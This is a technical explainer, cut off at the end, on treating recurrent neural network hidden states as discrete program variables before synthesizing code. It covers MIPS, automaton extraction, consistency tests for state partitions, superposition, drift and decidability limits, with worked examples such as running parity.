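# Treating neural hidden states as discrete program variables before synthesizing code

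## What it means to read a hidden state as a program variable

A trained neural network computes with vectors of real numbers, called activations. A human-written program computes with named quantities, such as a counter, a flag or a carry bit, that each take only certain values. Several methods try to turn the first kind of computation into the second. They record a network's activations while it performs a task, replace each activation vector with one of a countable set of values (discretization or quantization), and search for short formulas that link those values. The result is source code that a person can read, test and, in simple cases, prove correct. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used one such method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), to obtain Python code from small networks. All these methods assume that the activations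 already behaved like program variables before discretization.

### Networks and machines with states

Most of this work concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. At step t the network takes the current input $x_t$ and the vector $h_{t-1}$ left over from the previous step, and computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, $y_t$ is the output, and training determines the functions f and g. Everything the network retains about earlier inputs must pass through $h_t$. If the task is to output the running total of the inputs, a single number is enough memory, though the network need not store the total directly. The program that Michaud and colleagues recovered for this task starts its variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. This gives the correct total, but nobody would recognize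 the variable as a counter from one activation.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives one definition that covers both recurrent networks and finite state machines. Each has an input alphabet, a set Q of states, a starting state, a transition function from a state and an input to the next state, and an output function on states. Q is the space of real vectors for a recurrent network and a finite set for a finite state machine. For instance, a finite state machine that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with no three zeros in a row needs four states: no zero just seen, one zero, two zeros, and a dead state for strings that already contain three zeros in a row.

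There are finitely many states and inputs, so a lookup table with one row for each pair of state and input can describe the machine's whole behaviour. The table for the machine above has eight rows.

### Running parity

The smallest useful example is running parity. After each bit of a sequence the network must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so that 1, 0, 1, 1 yields 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose, as an illustration, that a trained network has a hidden state of one number, which lies near 0.1 after an even count and near 0.9 after an odd one. Rounding it gives a bit, a. With b for the incoming bit, the lookup table has four rows:

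| State a | Input b | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next state is 1 exactly when a and b differ, which is the "exclusive or" operation. In Python the table shrinks to one line inside a loop:

```
a = a ^ b
```

MIPS returned this same update for a network trained on running parity, and that network did have a one-dimensional hidden state. The line of code is correct for sequences of any length, but the network isn't guaranteed to be, because Michaud and colleagues trained and tested it only on short sequences.

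### Why the synthesizer gets the states

Program synthesis means constructing a program from a specification. In programming by example, the specification is a set of sample inputs and their expected outputs. For instance, the task might be to find a program that turns 1, 0, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 0, 1 and also fits several other such pairs. Symbolic regression is a narrower task, the search for a short formula that reproduces given input-output pairs. Given (1, 2) → 4, (2, 2) → 6 and (3, 1) → 7, it should return 2u + v, where u and v are the two inputs. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the search is practical only when the answer is short.

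Suppose a synthesizer is given running parity only as pairs of input and output sequences. The tenth output depends on all ten inputs, and a formula for it that lists each odd case, joined by "or", needs 512 clauses. A loop is far shorter, but to find it the synthesizer has to choose all at once how many variables there are, their initial values, how they change, and how the output depends on them. A wrong output does not show which of these choices was wrong.

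Hidden states let the synthesizer split that search and fit f and g separately, because every step of every run supplies an example of f (old state, input, new state) and one of g (state, output). In an idealized case where each position can hold any of ten symbols, a program of twelve symbols has 10¹² candidates, while three formulas of four symbols each have 30,000 in total.

Hidden states can also reveal variables that never appear in the output. The binary adder that MIPS recovered keeps two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry, but outputs only the digit. With nothing carried in, 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both output 0, but only 1 + 1 produces a carry. An observer who sees only the outputs has to infer the carry from later digits, whereas the hidden states form separate clusters for the two cases, which lets an observer look for the carry's update rule separately from the digit's.

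Splitting the search in this way predates MIPS. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) modeled systems of interacting particles using networks built around three separate internal functions, fitted a formula to each function independently, and then replaced the functions with the formulas. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a variant of the transformer (the architecture behind current language models) whose arithmetic modules typically take only two numbers each as input. This makes the formula search small enough that, by their account, it reliably finds exact expressions.

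Michaud and colleagues call their approach "search-free" because the network learns the program during training. The label is a little generous, since the method still ends with a formula search, but the reasoning is sound because training has already determined what information the network stores and how it updates that information. Synthesis is then closer to translation than to search. It also depends on how the analyst divided the activations into variables, and a bad division yields long formulas, or tidy formulas for something the network does not do.

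### From automata to code

Reading networks as automata goes back at least to Minsky's 1967 book on finite and infinite machines. In the early 1990s Giles and co-workers, and separately Watrous and Kuhn, trained recurrent networks on simple formal languages and extracted finite automata from them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) recounts this history. Giles's group divided the range of each hidden unit into bins, so that with a threshold of 0.5 the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). The number of cells in such a grid grows exponentially with the number of units, and from 1993 other groups turned to clustering algorithms, which place the divisions according to where the activations lie. Researchers still use the method that emerged, which is to group the hidden states, count the transitions between groups,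 and merge groups that behave alike. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) applied it to gated recurrent networks, which had by then displaced the simple ones. Later work built the discretization into the network, using narrow quantized bottlenecks and learned codebooks of vectors.

Automaton extraction usually produces a diagram of numbered states, whereas the journal version of the MIPS paper, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), describes its aim as "factoring network hidden states into discrete variables", with formulas for the transitions. Two works from 2026 extend this approach to transformers. Zhang and colleagues train their transformer to become discrete, so that it doesn't need rounding afterwards. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and searches for code that approximates single attention heads, the components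 that route information between positions in a text. It reports that such programs could replace a substantial fraction of the heads in language models without much change in the models' behaviour.

### Three claims in one assumption

To treat a hidden state as a set of program variables is to claim three things about the network.

1. It has few distinguishable states: the activation vectors that occur in practice fall into a small number of groups.
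2. The states factor: several quantities, such as a digit and a carry, together identify the group, and each has a short update rule.
3. The updates respect the groups. If c(h) is the group of h, then whenever c(h) = c(h′), the two states give the same output, and c(f(h, x)) = c(f(h′, x)) for every input x.

Any one of these can be false while another is true.

Hidden states are easier to read as a program variable when they fall into a small number of groups. A network that reads strings of up to ten bits can reach at most 2,047 hidden states, counting the initial one, because there are only that many strings. Michaud and colleagues remark that a network with discrete training data will be a finite state machine, which is true in this sense but doesn't guarantee that the machine is readable. Parity needs only two groups, but a network that kept all 2,047 histories visibly apart would also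 be finite, and the resulting table would be little better than a transcript of its runs. MIPS could not recover programs for tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to the networks storing the relevant information in continuous variables. They call the finite-state picture "a key assumption" of the method. Having somewhat too many groups is a lesser problem, because standard algorithms merge any two states that give the same outputs for every continuation of the input.

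A network with few states may still have none that factor into separate variables. For example, a seven-state machine with randomly chosen transitions can be described by a lookup table, but very likely has no formula much shorter than the table.

A network can also separate its variables without making them discrete. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. The network saw a single stream of tokens from a vocabulary of 433, with no hint that each token combined five parts. Tracking all joint possibilities would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. During training the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions, in five orthogonal subspaces. Each subspace held a continuously varying summary of what the past implied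 about one process, and these processes are known to produce fractal patterns of activations, which no short list of values would capture. The data were synthetic, with a structure the experimenters had chosen, so the result is better evidence that networks can separate variables than of how often they do. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned the separated form first, which made them less accurate, and added dimensions only later. A clean division into variables may therefore be the network's own approximation, one that has already lost information before anyone rounds the activations to discrete values.

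Consistent updates are the easiest of the three to take for granted. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* plots hidden states in two dimensions, finds clusters, and treats them as the states of an automaton. Clusters in a plot are evidence for few states, but they do not show where the members of a cluster go next. Wang and colleagues describe the problem that arises when the analyst asks for too few clusters. If the clustering merges two true states that move to different places on the same input, the merged state appears to jump at random between two successors, even though the network is deterministic. Marzouk describes the usual fix, which is to keep the more frequent transition and discard the other. This gives a clean transition table but removes the evidence that two states were wrongly merged.

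Kolen raised a deeper objection in 1994. A recurrent network is a nonlinear dynamical system, so two nearly identical hidden states can drift apart exponentially fast, in which case no finite partition stays consistent for long. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven small formal languages and found that extraction hardly depended on the network's initial hidden state, which is reassuring for automata of three to six states. But *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) cites an earlier observation by Zeng and Smyth that the clusters become unstable as sequences get longer. Wang and colleagues also found that some extracted automata classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. This helps anyone who wants a working program, but it also means the automaton doesn't describe the network accurately, since the network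 evidently drifted and the automaton cannot.

### Superposition

Superposition is a particular problem for the factoring claim. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. For example, three on-off features can be stored in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and each feature can be read by projecting the state onto its vector. When only the first feature is on, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold at zero recovers the right answer. When all three are on, the vectors cancel and the state is zero, the same as when all three are off, so no rounding rule can separate the two cases. This does little harm to the network if the features seldom occur together, but it still makes a formula search harder, because each coordinate of the plane mixes several features and an update to one changes the readings of the others. Zhang and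 colleagues name this entanglement as a main obstacle to extracting formulas from ordinary transformers, and they designed their architecture to avoid it by storing each variable as a separate number. Overlap is harmless when there are enough dimensions. Michaud and colleagues found that their networks usually stored n integers in n dimensions along non-orthogonal directions, which a linear change of coordinates can separate.

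## Testing whether the hidden states are discrete enough

Before searching for formulas, an analyst can use recorded activations to check whether a partition of the hidden states is consistent. The analyst doesn't need to know what the groups stand for.

1. Run the network on many input sequences. Store every hidden state with its output, the next input and the hidden state that follows.
2. Cluster the stored vectors, erring toward too many groups, since nothing later in the process will split a bad one.
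3. For each group and each input symbol, count the groups into which the next states fall. In a consistent partition the answer is always one. Check too that each group has a single output.
4. Repeat with longer sequences, keeping the old groups, and see whether states turn up that fit none of them or that move somewhere new.

Even a small rate of exceptions in step 3 compounds over many steps. If 3% of states at each step, independently, move to a different group from the one in the table, only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of twenty-step runs follow the table all the way. The test also depends on how the states are collected. Marzouk notes that extraction by breadth-first search stops following a sequence once it reaches a group already visited, so it never encounters conflicting transitions. The network still contains those conflicts, so random sequences make a better test.

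The task determines whether two histories should share a group. A program can treat two strings w and v as the same state if the correct outputs after wz and vz agree for every continuation z. Marzouk relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which states that a finite machine can recognize a language exactly when this rule sorts histories into finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class, so running parity, which has two classes, needs two states.

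There is also a stricter version of the test, which *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* sets out (the abbreviation stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network). Each machine state $q_i$ gets a region $X_i$ of the hidden space. The regions must not overlap, though they may leave parts of the space unassigned, and the network's initial state must lie in the region of the machine's starting state. If the machine moves from $q_j$ to $q_i$ on symbol k, then

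$$f_k(X_j) \subseteq X_i,$$

where $f_k$ is the network's update on that symbol. This covers every point of the region, including points that no recorded run visited. Recorded activations can therefore refute the condition but can't establish it.

### Finite does not mean few

The argument by Michaud and colleagues that discrete inputs make the network a finite state machine holds only for inputs of bounded length. If inputs can be any length, the set of hidden states is countable but may be infinite. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) prove that the set stays finite if all weights are whole numbers and the activation function clips values to the range from 0 to 1, because every unit is then always exactly 0 or 1. With d units that still allows $2^d$ states, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred units.

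When a network has only a few distinct hidden states, that is a result of its training, because discrete inputs alone would still allow a different state for every input history. The binary adder in MIPS reads ten pairs of bits, which gives almost 1.4 million possible histories, yet the 10,000 hidden states that Michaud and colleagues plotted fell into four tight clusters.

Counting states at several maximum string lengths distinguishes the possibilities. The table below shows how many distinct hidden states each of four idealized networks reaches on all bit strings up to a given length.

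| What the hidden state holds | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of ones | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| h′ = 0.5h + x, starting at 0 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Every history kept apart | 63 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |

A network can still be discrete enough if its number of hidden states grows with input length. A counter, for example, needs a new state for each new total, but an integer variable describes it well. It is a bad sign if the number of states doubles with each extra symbol.

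The third row is the deceptive one, because its states form a perfect lattice. After ten steps the hidden state is

$$h = x_{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_9 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_8 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{512}x_1,$$

which takes 1,024 values at an exact spacing of 2⁻⁹. A lattice-fitting algorithm of the kind MIPS uses would report an integer k = 512h with no rounding error at all, and a formula search would find a short update rule:

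```
k = k // 2 + 512 * x
```

The binary form of k lists the ten inputs, latest first. The integer is therefore the whole input history, and the program only stores it. An eleventh input reveals this, because half of the possible states then fall between the old lattice points.

Whether such a network has a usable partition depends on what it outputs. If it outputs the latest bit by testing whether h is at least 1, two groups are enough (h below 1 and h at or above 1), because the next group depends only on the next input. Clustering wouldn't find these groups, because the points are evenly spaced. An analyst would have to start from the table of 1,024 states and use a minimization algorithm to merge states that give the same output now and after any later inputs.

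The search can also fail when the states are nearly discrete. MIPS did not solve the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to noise and non-linearity, which left the wrong integer in a few entries of the lookup table. A person could guess the formula from that table, but the search accepts only formulas that fit every entry.

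### Drift

Tests on short sequences can also miss an error that accumulates. Suppose a network adds up its integer inputs but gains an error of 0.01 at every step, so that h′ = h + x + 0.01. After t steps the hidden state is the true total plus 0.01t. Rounding recovers the total until step 50, when the error reaches 0.5 and the state is halfway between two integers. From step 51 on, the rounded value is at least one too high.

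The MIPS benchmark uses lists of 10 or 20 items, and at those lengths the error would be at most 0.2. Every check would pass, and the synthesized line `a = a + x` would be correct at all lengths, even though the network would not be.

An analyst could detect this drift without running all fifty steps, because a plot of the distance to the nearest integer against the step number would show a straight rising line within the first ten. If the network instead pulled its state back toward the integers, removing a tenth of the existing error at each step before adding the new 0.01, the error would level off at 0.1 and never reach the midpoint. The two cases look alike in a cluster plot of short runs, so it helps to record how the error changes over time as well as its size.

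### How states merge during training

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a network comes to have few states, using the task of running parity. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with one layer of 100 units on all bit strings of up to ten bits, using small initial weights and no regularization. During training they repeatedly extracted an automaton from the network. They treated the hidden vector after each string as a state and merged two states if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

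At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because small random weights send all strings to nearly the same hidden state. It then expanded into a complete tree that fitted each training string separately. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. At that point the error fell suddenly on sequences of all lengths, including 10,000-bit sequences, a thousand times longer than any in training.

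If no transition from a merged state leads to a new one, the network generalizes to longer inputs, because they can only revisit states on which it is already right. Strictly, this requires merged states to be identical, and a 1% cutoff leaves small differences that could in principle grow. The runs on 10,000 bits are good evidence that these differences don't grow in this network.

Hidden states are very unlikely to merge by chance in a space of 100 dimensions. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings should produce the same output and the network gets only the first right. Moving the second string's hidden state toward the first's also moves its output toward the correct value, so gradient descent (the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error) tends to pull the two states together.

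They turn this into a model of two nearby hidden states that training can move freely, followed by N possible continuations, each with its own smooth output function. After a linear approximation they solve for the squared distance at the end of training:

$$\lVert dh\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}.$$

$A_{\text{low}}$ measures how much the two states' correct outputs differ across the continuations, and is zero only if those outputs agree on every continuation. $A_{\text{high}}$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with N and with how strongly the initial outputs depend on the difference between the two states. The states merge, with zero distance between them, exactly when $A_{\text{low}} = 0$ and $A_{\text{high}} < 0$.

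The first condition is the Myhill–Nerode criterion restricted to continuations in the training data, so gradient descent merges only states that a correct program could also merge. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same future outputs. The second condition requires enough data and small enough initial weights, and is easier to meet for longer strings because, with small weights, each application of the update shrinks the distance between states.

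This second condition produces a sharp boundary. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights. All their networks fitted the training set, but accuracy on 100-bit sequences jumped from chance to 100% once both the amount of data and the weight scale were favorable. Networks on the wrong side of the boundary had kept the tree. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has kept the tree, which is a strong reason to run the consistency test.

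The same theory predicts that some equivalent states won't merge. States for short strings often stay separate, as do pairs that never come close during training, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard minimization algorithm (Hopcroft's) reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Finding fifteen clusters where the task needs two therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn the task.

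The tree may appear first because two states that should merge initially drift apart when one moves faster than the other. A hidden state that follows n inputs results from n applications of the same weights, so a change to the weights moves it roughly n times as much as a state that follows one input. Consistent with this, van Rossem and Saxe saw more early separation in pairs of states whose input strings differed more in length.

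A fixed cutoff could produce apparent mergers if all the states moved closer together, but the average distance between states rose throughout training. Results were similar on randomly generated automata of up to seven states and with a different activation function. Their model leaves out noise, regularization and interactions among more than two states. They also caution that an automaton may be an incomplete description when the data are complex or continuous.

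In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the number of distinct hidden states did not rise and fall as it did in the recurrent network, though the number of distinct attention patterns did. The count also depended heavily on the cutoff. A much larger or smaller cutoff gave either one state or the maximum number at every stage of training. The transformer result is therefore considerably weaker evidence than the parity result.

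### Whether the observer creates the automaton

Clustering always returns groups, even for a system that has no discrete states. This is the basis of Kolen's objection in *Fool's Gold*. He points out that in automata theory, future outputs alone determine whether two states are the same, whereas clustering relies on closeness in hidden space.

Kolen's example is a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A smaller ball would only have delayed the spread. It is also very hard to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many from their outputs alone. Kolen chose the weights to produce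 this spreading, so the example shows that it can happen but not how often it happens in trained networks.

A second argument is that a system's apparent complexity depends on how an observer partitions its states. For example, an observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is to the right (r) or left (l) of a line. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, these records form a context-free language that no finite machine can recognize, because recognizing it requires unbounded counting. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, the records form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a dynamical system counts as a finite automaton.

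This second argument seems to me to prove less than it claims.

A wheel of any one speed yields at most three kinds of "sentence" under the two-way division, so much of the complexity comes from pooling wheels of different speeds. Neither division would pass the consistency test, because dots on the left sometimes stay there and sometimes cross over. The observer can choose any partition, but the system's dynamics determine whether it is consistent. The chaotic network is a more serious problem because no finite partition of it lasts.

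Kolen himself allows an exception for engineering. If someone trains a network only to extract a finite machine from it and then discards the network, the network's actual dynamics may not matter.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the smallest machine for that computation. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a network that does this robustly must have a separate closed region for each machine state, each with a nonempty interior, so that it contains whole neighborhoods and not just isolated points. Each region consists of all the starting points from which the network behaves like the machine in that state. A region may therefore contain several clusters, which fits the redundant states in the parity network.

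Networks with noise in their hidden states can carry out only finite-state computations. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired a technical error in the original proof of this result.

A small change to the halving example shows why noise has this effect. Let h′ = 0.4h + x. States whose latest bit was 0 now lie between 0 and 0.67, and those whose latest bit was 1 lie between 1 and 1.67, leaving a gap of 0.33. Within each band, a gap of 0.13 separates the two values of the previous bit, and the gap for each earlier bit is 0.4 times as wide as the one before. Noise of up to 0.01 per step can displace a state by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.017, so two bands stay separate only if the gap between them is wider than about 0.033. The gaps for the latest three bits (0.33, 0.13 and 0.05) are wide enough, but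 the fourth, at 0.02, is too narrow. Eight states therefore remain distinct, and noise blurs the differences due to earlier bits. With the original factor of 0.5, the gaps shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, so eventually even the latest bit is unreliable.

This suggests extending the test by adding a little noise to the hidden state and seeing which groups remain distinct. Testing is still necessary because Casey's theorem applies only to networks that robustly perform a finite-state computation, and good results on short strings don't show that a network does. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that instead learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages and generalize in ways that no finite automaton can.

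Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, looked for a guarantee that covers all input lengths. His certificate is a forward-invariant set, a region of hidden space that the network cannot leave whatever input comes next, with a positive margin for the output. He proved that a language can have one only if its smallest automaton contains an accepting state that it never leaves. "Contains three zeros in a row" meets this requirement because later symbols can't undo it. "Contains no three zeros in a row" and parity do not, so this certificate is unavailable for parity, the task on which van Rossem and Saxe saw generalization to 10,000 bits. A network without the certificate may still be correct, but proving it would require several regions that map into one another.

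### What can be decided

No general procedure can determine whether an extracted automaton matches the network on every input. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves this for recurrent language models, which assign a weight to each string, with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

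The proof uses an older construction in which a recurrent network simulates any computer program. One hidden unit can store a stack of bits as the digits of a fraction in base 4, much as the halving unit stores its history. Another unit stays at 0 until the simulated program halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera arranged the output so that the network matches a certain one-state automaton exactly if the program never halts. A procedure for testing equivalence would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because the distance would be zero exactly when they are equivalent. Limiting the comparison to strings up to a given length makes the problem decidable but still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

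If the weights a network assigns to strings form a probability distribution, it becomes possible to decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than c on a single string. The procedure lists strings until both models have assigned the list a total probability of at least 1 − c. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under either model, so the models cannot differ by more than c on any of them. However, the list may be extremely long. The version restricted to strings of bounded length is NP-hard even for networks whose numbers have only two bits of precision, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected.

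These results are less discouraging for program synthesis than they sound. The undecidable cases involve networks built to simulate arbitrary programs with unlimited numerical precision, which training is unlikely to produce. In the NP-hardness proof, the network has no working memory, and the difficulty comes from an automaton that branches at random among many paths. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the deterministic tables that clustering produces. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence remains undecidable for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

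A network on real hardware has finite precision, and so finitely many states, but a hundred 32-bit units allow 2³²⁰⁰ of them. A much smaller bound would help. If two deterministic machines with p and q states differ, they differ on some string of at most p + q − 2 symbols. Trying every bit string of up to twenty bits, about two million runs, is therefore enough to compare a two-state program with a network known to have at most twenty states. Van Rossem and Saxe require agreement only on strings up to the size of the task's own automaton. That may be enough for networks whose states merged in the way they describe, but in general a machine with redundant states can match a smaller one on every short string and diverge on longer ones. The general test therefore needs a bound on the network's states, and counting clusters in recorded runs only estimates it.

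## Fitting bits and integer lattices to a trained network

MIPS trains many networks on the same task, keeps a small one that makes no test errors, and rewrites that network's weights in simpler coordinates. It then assigns bits or integers to the hidden states. The variables in the final program depend on all these choices, some of which reflect a preference for short programs more than anything in the network.

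### Searching for a small network

The search varies five numbers: the dimension n of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the two smaller networks that compute the update f and the output g. Michaud and colleagues allow up to 128 hidden dimensions, and each smaller network can be up to 256 units wide and three layers deep, which gives 75,497,472 combinations. They rank these by the number of layers in g, with smaller values first, and break ties by the number of layers in f, then the hidden dimension, the width of g and the width of f.

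The search starts at position 65,536 in this ranking, a network with two hidden dimensions and every other setting at its minimum. It trains five copies from different random weights and tests them on a batch of 65,536 examples. If none is perfect, the search multiplies the position by $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, so roughly forty jumps cover the whole list. After the first success, a binary search looks for the earliest position that also works.

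The binary search may miss the first position in the ranking that works. It assumes that if one position works, all later ones do too, but the narrowest two-dimensional network comes directly after the widest one-dimensional one. This probably happened on the task of computing the absolute difference between the last two numbers, the only one of the 62 tasks for which the search chose a network with two layers in g. A network with a single layer in g would rank ahead of it, and such a network exists, because three ReLU units in f are enough to store the latest number and the absolute difference side by side.

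Because n ranks above the widths, the search prefers compact codes. Consider the task of reporting the parity of the last two bits. The three-unit network just described would solve it, since the absolute difference of two bits is their parity, and it would have 23 weights and biases in total. The search chose a network with one hidden dimension and 229 units in f, which has more than 900, because one dimension beats two whatever the width. The network therefore keeps two bits of memory in a single number, and the clusters for the four combinations all lie along one line. (These widths follow the table in the journal version by Michaud and colleagues. The preprint has the columns for f and g the other way round, which doesn't fit the programs that MIPS generated.)

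Networks that store integers showed less of this packing. A network must store k + 1 numbers to output the number from k steps earlier, and the smallest successful networks had k + 1 dimensions. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one dimension. The largest network, for a task that reduces a strip of gray pixels to black and white, had 81 dimensions.

A network can use a shortcut and still reach perfect accuracy. For the task of combining two bits with "and", the search chose a network that is linear throughout, although "and" is not a linear function. This works because only the rounded output has to be right. If the network outputs −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for zero, one and two ones, rounding gives 0, 0 and 1. The loss function is ½ log(1 + error²), so an error of 0.25 on every example gives 0.0303, which matches the test loss in the table. The hidden number therefore tracks how many of the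 two bits are on, so it takes at least three distinct values in a task where a program needs one bit.

### Changing coordinates without changing behaviour

The weights of a freshly trained network look random, partly because the network could have stored the same information in many coordinate systems. Suppose that the update is linear apart from a constant, and write the output network so that its first step is linear too:

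$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b, \qquad y_t = G(U h_t + c).$$

Now pick any invertible matrix A and describe each hidden state by $\tilde h = Ah$. Multiplying the update by A gives

$$\tilde h_t = (AWA^{-1})\,\tilde h_{t-1} + (AV)\,x_t + Ab, \qquad y_t = G(UA^{-1}\tilde h_t + c).$$

The outputs are unchanged because $UA^{-1}\tilde h_t = Uh_t$. A network with weights $AWA^{-1}$, $AV$, $Ab$ and $UA^{-1}$ therefore behaves identically to the original, and random initialization determines which of these equivalent networks training produces.

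A small example shows how much this affects the code. A program that adds the last two numbers can store them as p (latest) and q (the one before):

```
p, q = x, p
y = p + q
```

It can also store their sum s in place of p:

```
s, q = s - q + x, s - q
y = s
```

Both programs turn the inputs 3, 5, 2 into 3, 8, 7. The second is correct, but it takes some work to see what it does. In a trained network, the coordinates may not even be whole numbers.

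MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights before it looks for variables. It applies five procedures, which Michaud and colleagues call normalizers, in a fixed order.

MIPS first whitens the hidden states. It runs the training data through the network, computes the uncentered covariance matrix $C$ of the hidden states, and multiplies each state by $C^{-1/2}$ so that the states have the same average square in every direction. It leaves out directions whose covariance is below 0.1, because rescaling them would amplify noise. Whitening is only meant to make the next calculation numerically stable, and that calculation undoes it.

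The Jordan step then looks for coordinates in which the variables don't influence one another. If W becomes diagonal, each variable's next value depends only on its own old value and the input. Some matrices do not allow this. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, gives the example

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and sends (1, 0) to zero. In a program this is a delay: one variable copies another, and the copied value disappears a step later. The Jordan normal form covers such cases. It is diagonal except for some ones just above the diagonal, each of which means that one variable's update also reads its neighbour. When the diagonal would contain complex numbers, MIPS combines them in pairs, and each pair becomes a rotation of two real variables.

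The weights of a trained network are never exact, and a small error can completely change a matrix's Jordan form. Suppose the lower left corner of the matrix above contains a small number δ. If δ = 0, the matrix is a pure delay. Otherwise it has two separate eigenvalues, ±√δ, and a diagonal form, but its eigenvectors are nearly parallel. With δ = 0.0001, the change of coordinates involves factors of 50, so a literal calculation would turn an almost perfect delay into two strange variables with large coefficients. MIPS treats the matrix as a delay whenever |δ| is below 0.7. This threshold is generous, but a wrong decision here affects only readability, because any invertible A leaves the outputs unchanged.

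The Toeplitz step simplifies how the input enters. Within each Jordan block, MIPS can multiply by an upper-triangular matrix that has the same value along each diagonal without changing the block. For example, in a two-variable delay with input weights (3, 2), the matrix with rows (½, −¾) and (0, ½) turns those weights into (0, 1). The input then enters only at the second variable, and the first variable copies it one step later.

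The remaining two steps, de-biasing and quantization, do more than change coordinates. De-biasing removes constants that the update adds in directions the next update ignores, and adjusts the output to compensate. For example, the MIPS program for repeating the current number sets its variable to 99 − x and outputs 99 minus the variable. The update doesn't use the variable's old value, so the 99 can be removed from both lines. MIPS treats a direction as ignored when its singular value is below 0.1, so the compensation is only approximate.

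Quantization rounds every weight and bias within 0.01 of an integer. This is usually what an analyst wants, but it can hide slow drift like the counter's in the previous section. With a recurrent weight of 0.995, a stored 5 shrinks by half a percent per step and first rounds to 4 at step 22. MIPS would round the weight to 1, and the resulting program would keep the 5 forever.

These methods work best when f is linear, as it is in 24 of the 62 networks. For the others, MIPS computes W as if the network had no ReLUs. Since f is only piecewise linear in those networks, the new coordinates are an educated guess.

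### One task, two programs

Liao prints two programs for the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, one that MIPS produced without the normalizers and one that it produced with them. Without them, the variables start at a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483 and e = 0, and the loop contains these lines:

```
next_a = -b+c+190
next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480
next_c = b-e+8
next_d = -b+e-x+472
next_e = a+b-e-187
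y = -d+483
```

(Here y uses the new value of d.) With the normalizers, all five variables start at zero:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
y = a+b+c+d+e
```

The second program keeps the last five numbers and adds them up. The first program gives the same outputs, and following one input through its update rules shows what each variable contains.

| Variable | Contents |
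|---|---|
| a | $198 - x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$ |
| b | $-11 + x_t + 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + x_{t-3} + x_{t-4}$ |
| c | $-3 + x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + x_{t-3} + x_{t-4}$ |
| d | $483 - (x_t + x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + x_{t-3} + x_{t-4})$ |
| e | $x_{t-1} + x_{t-4}$ |

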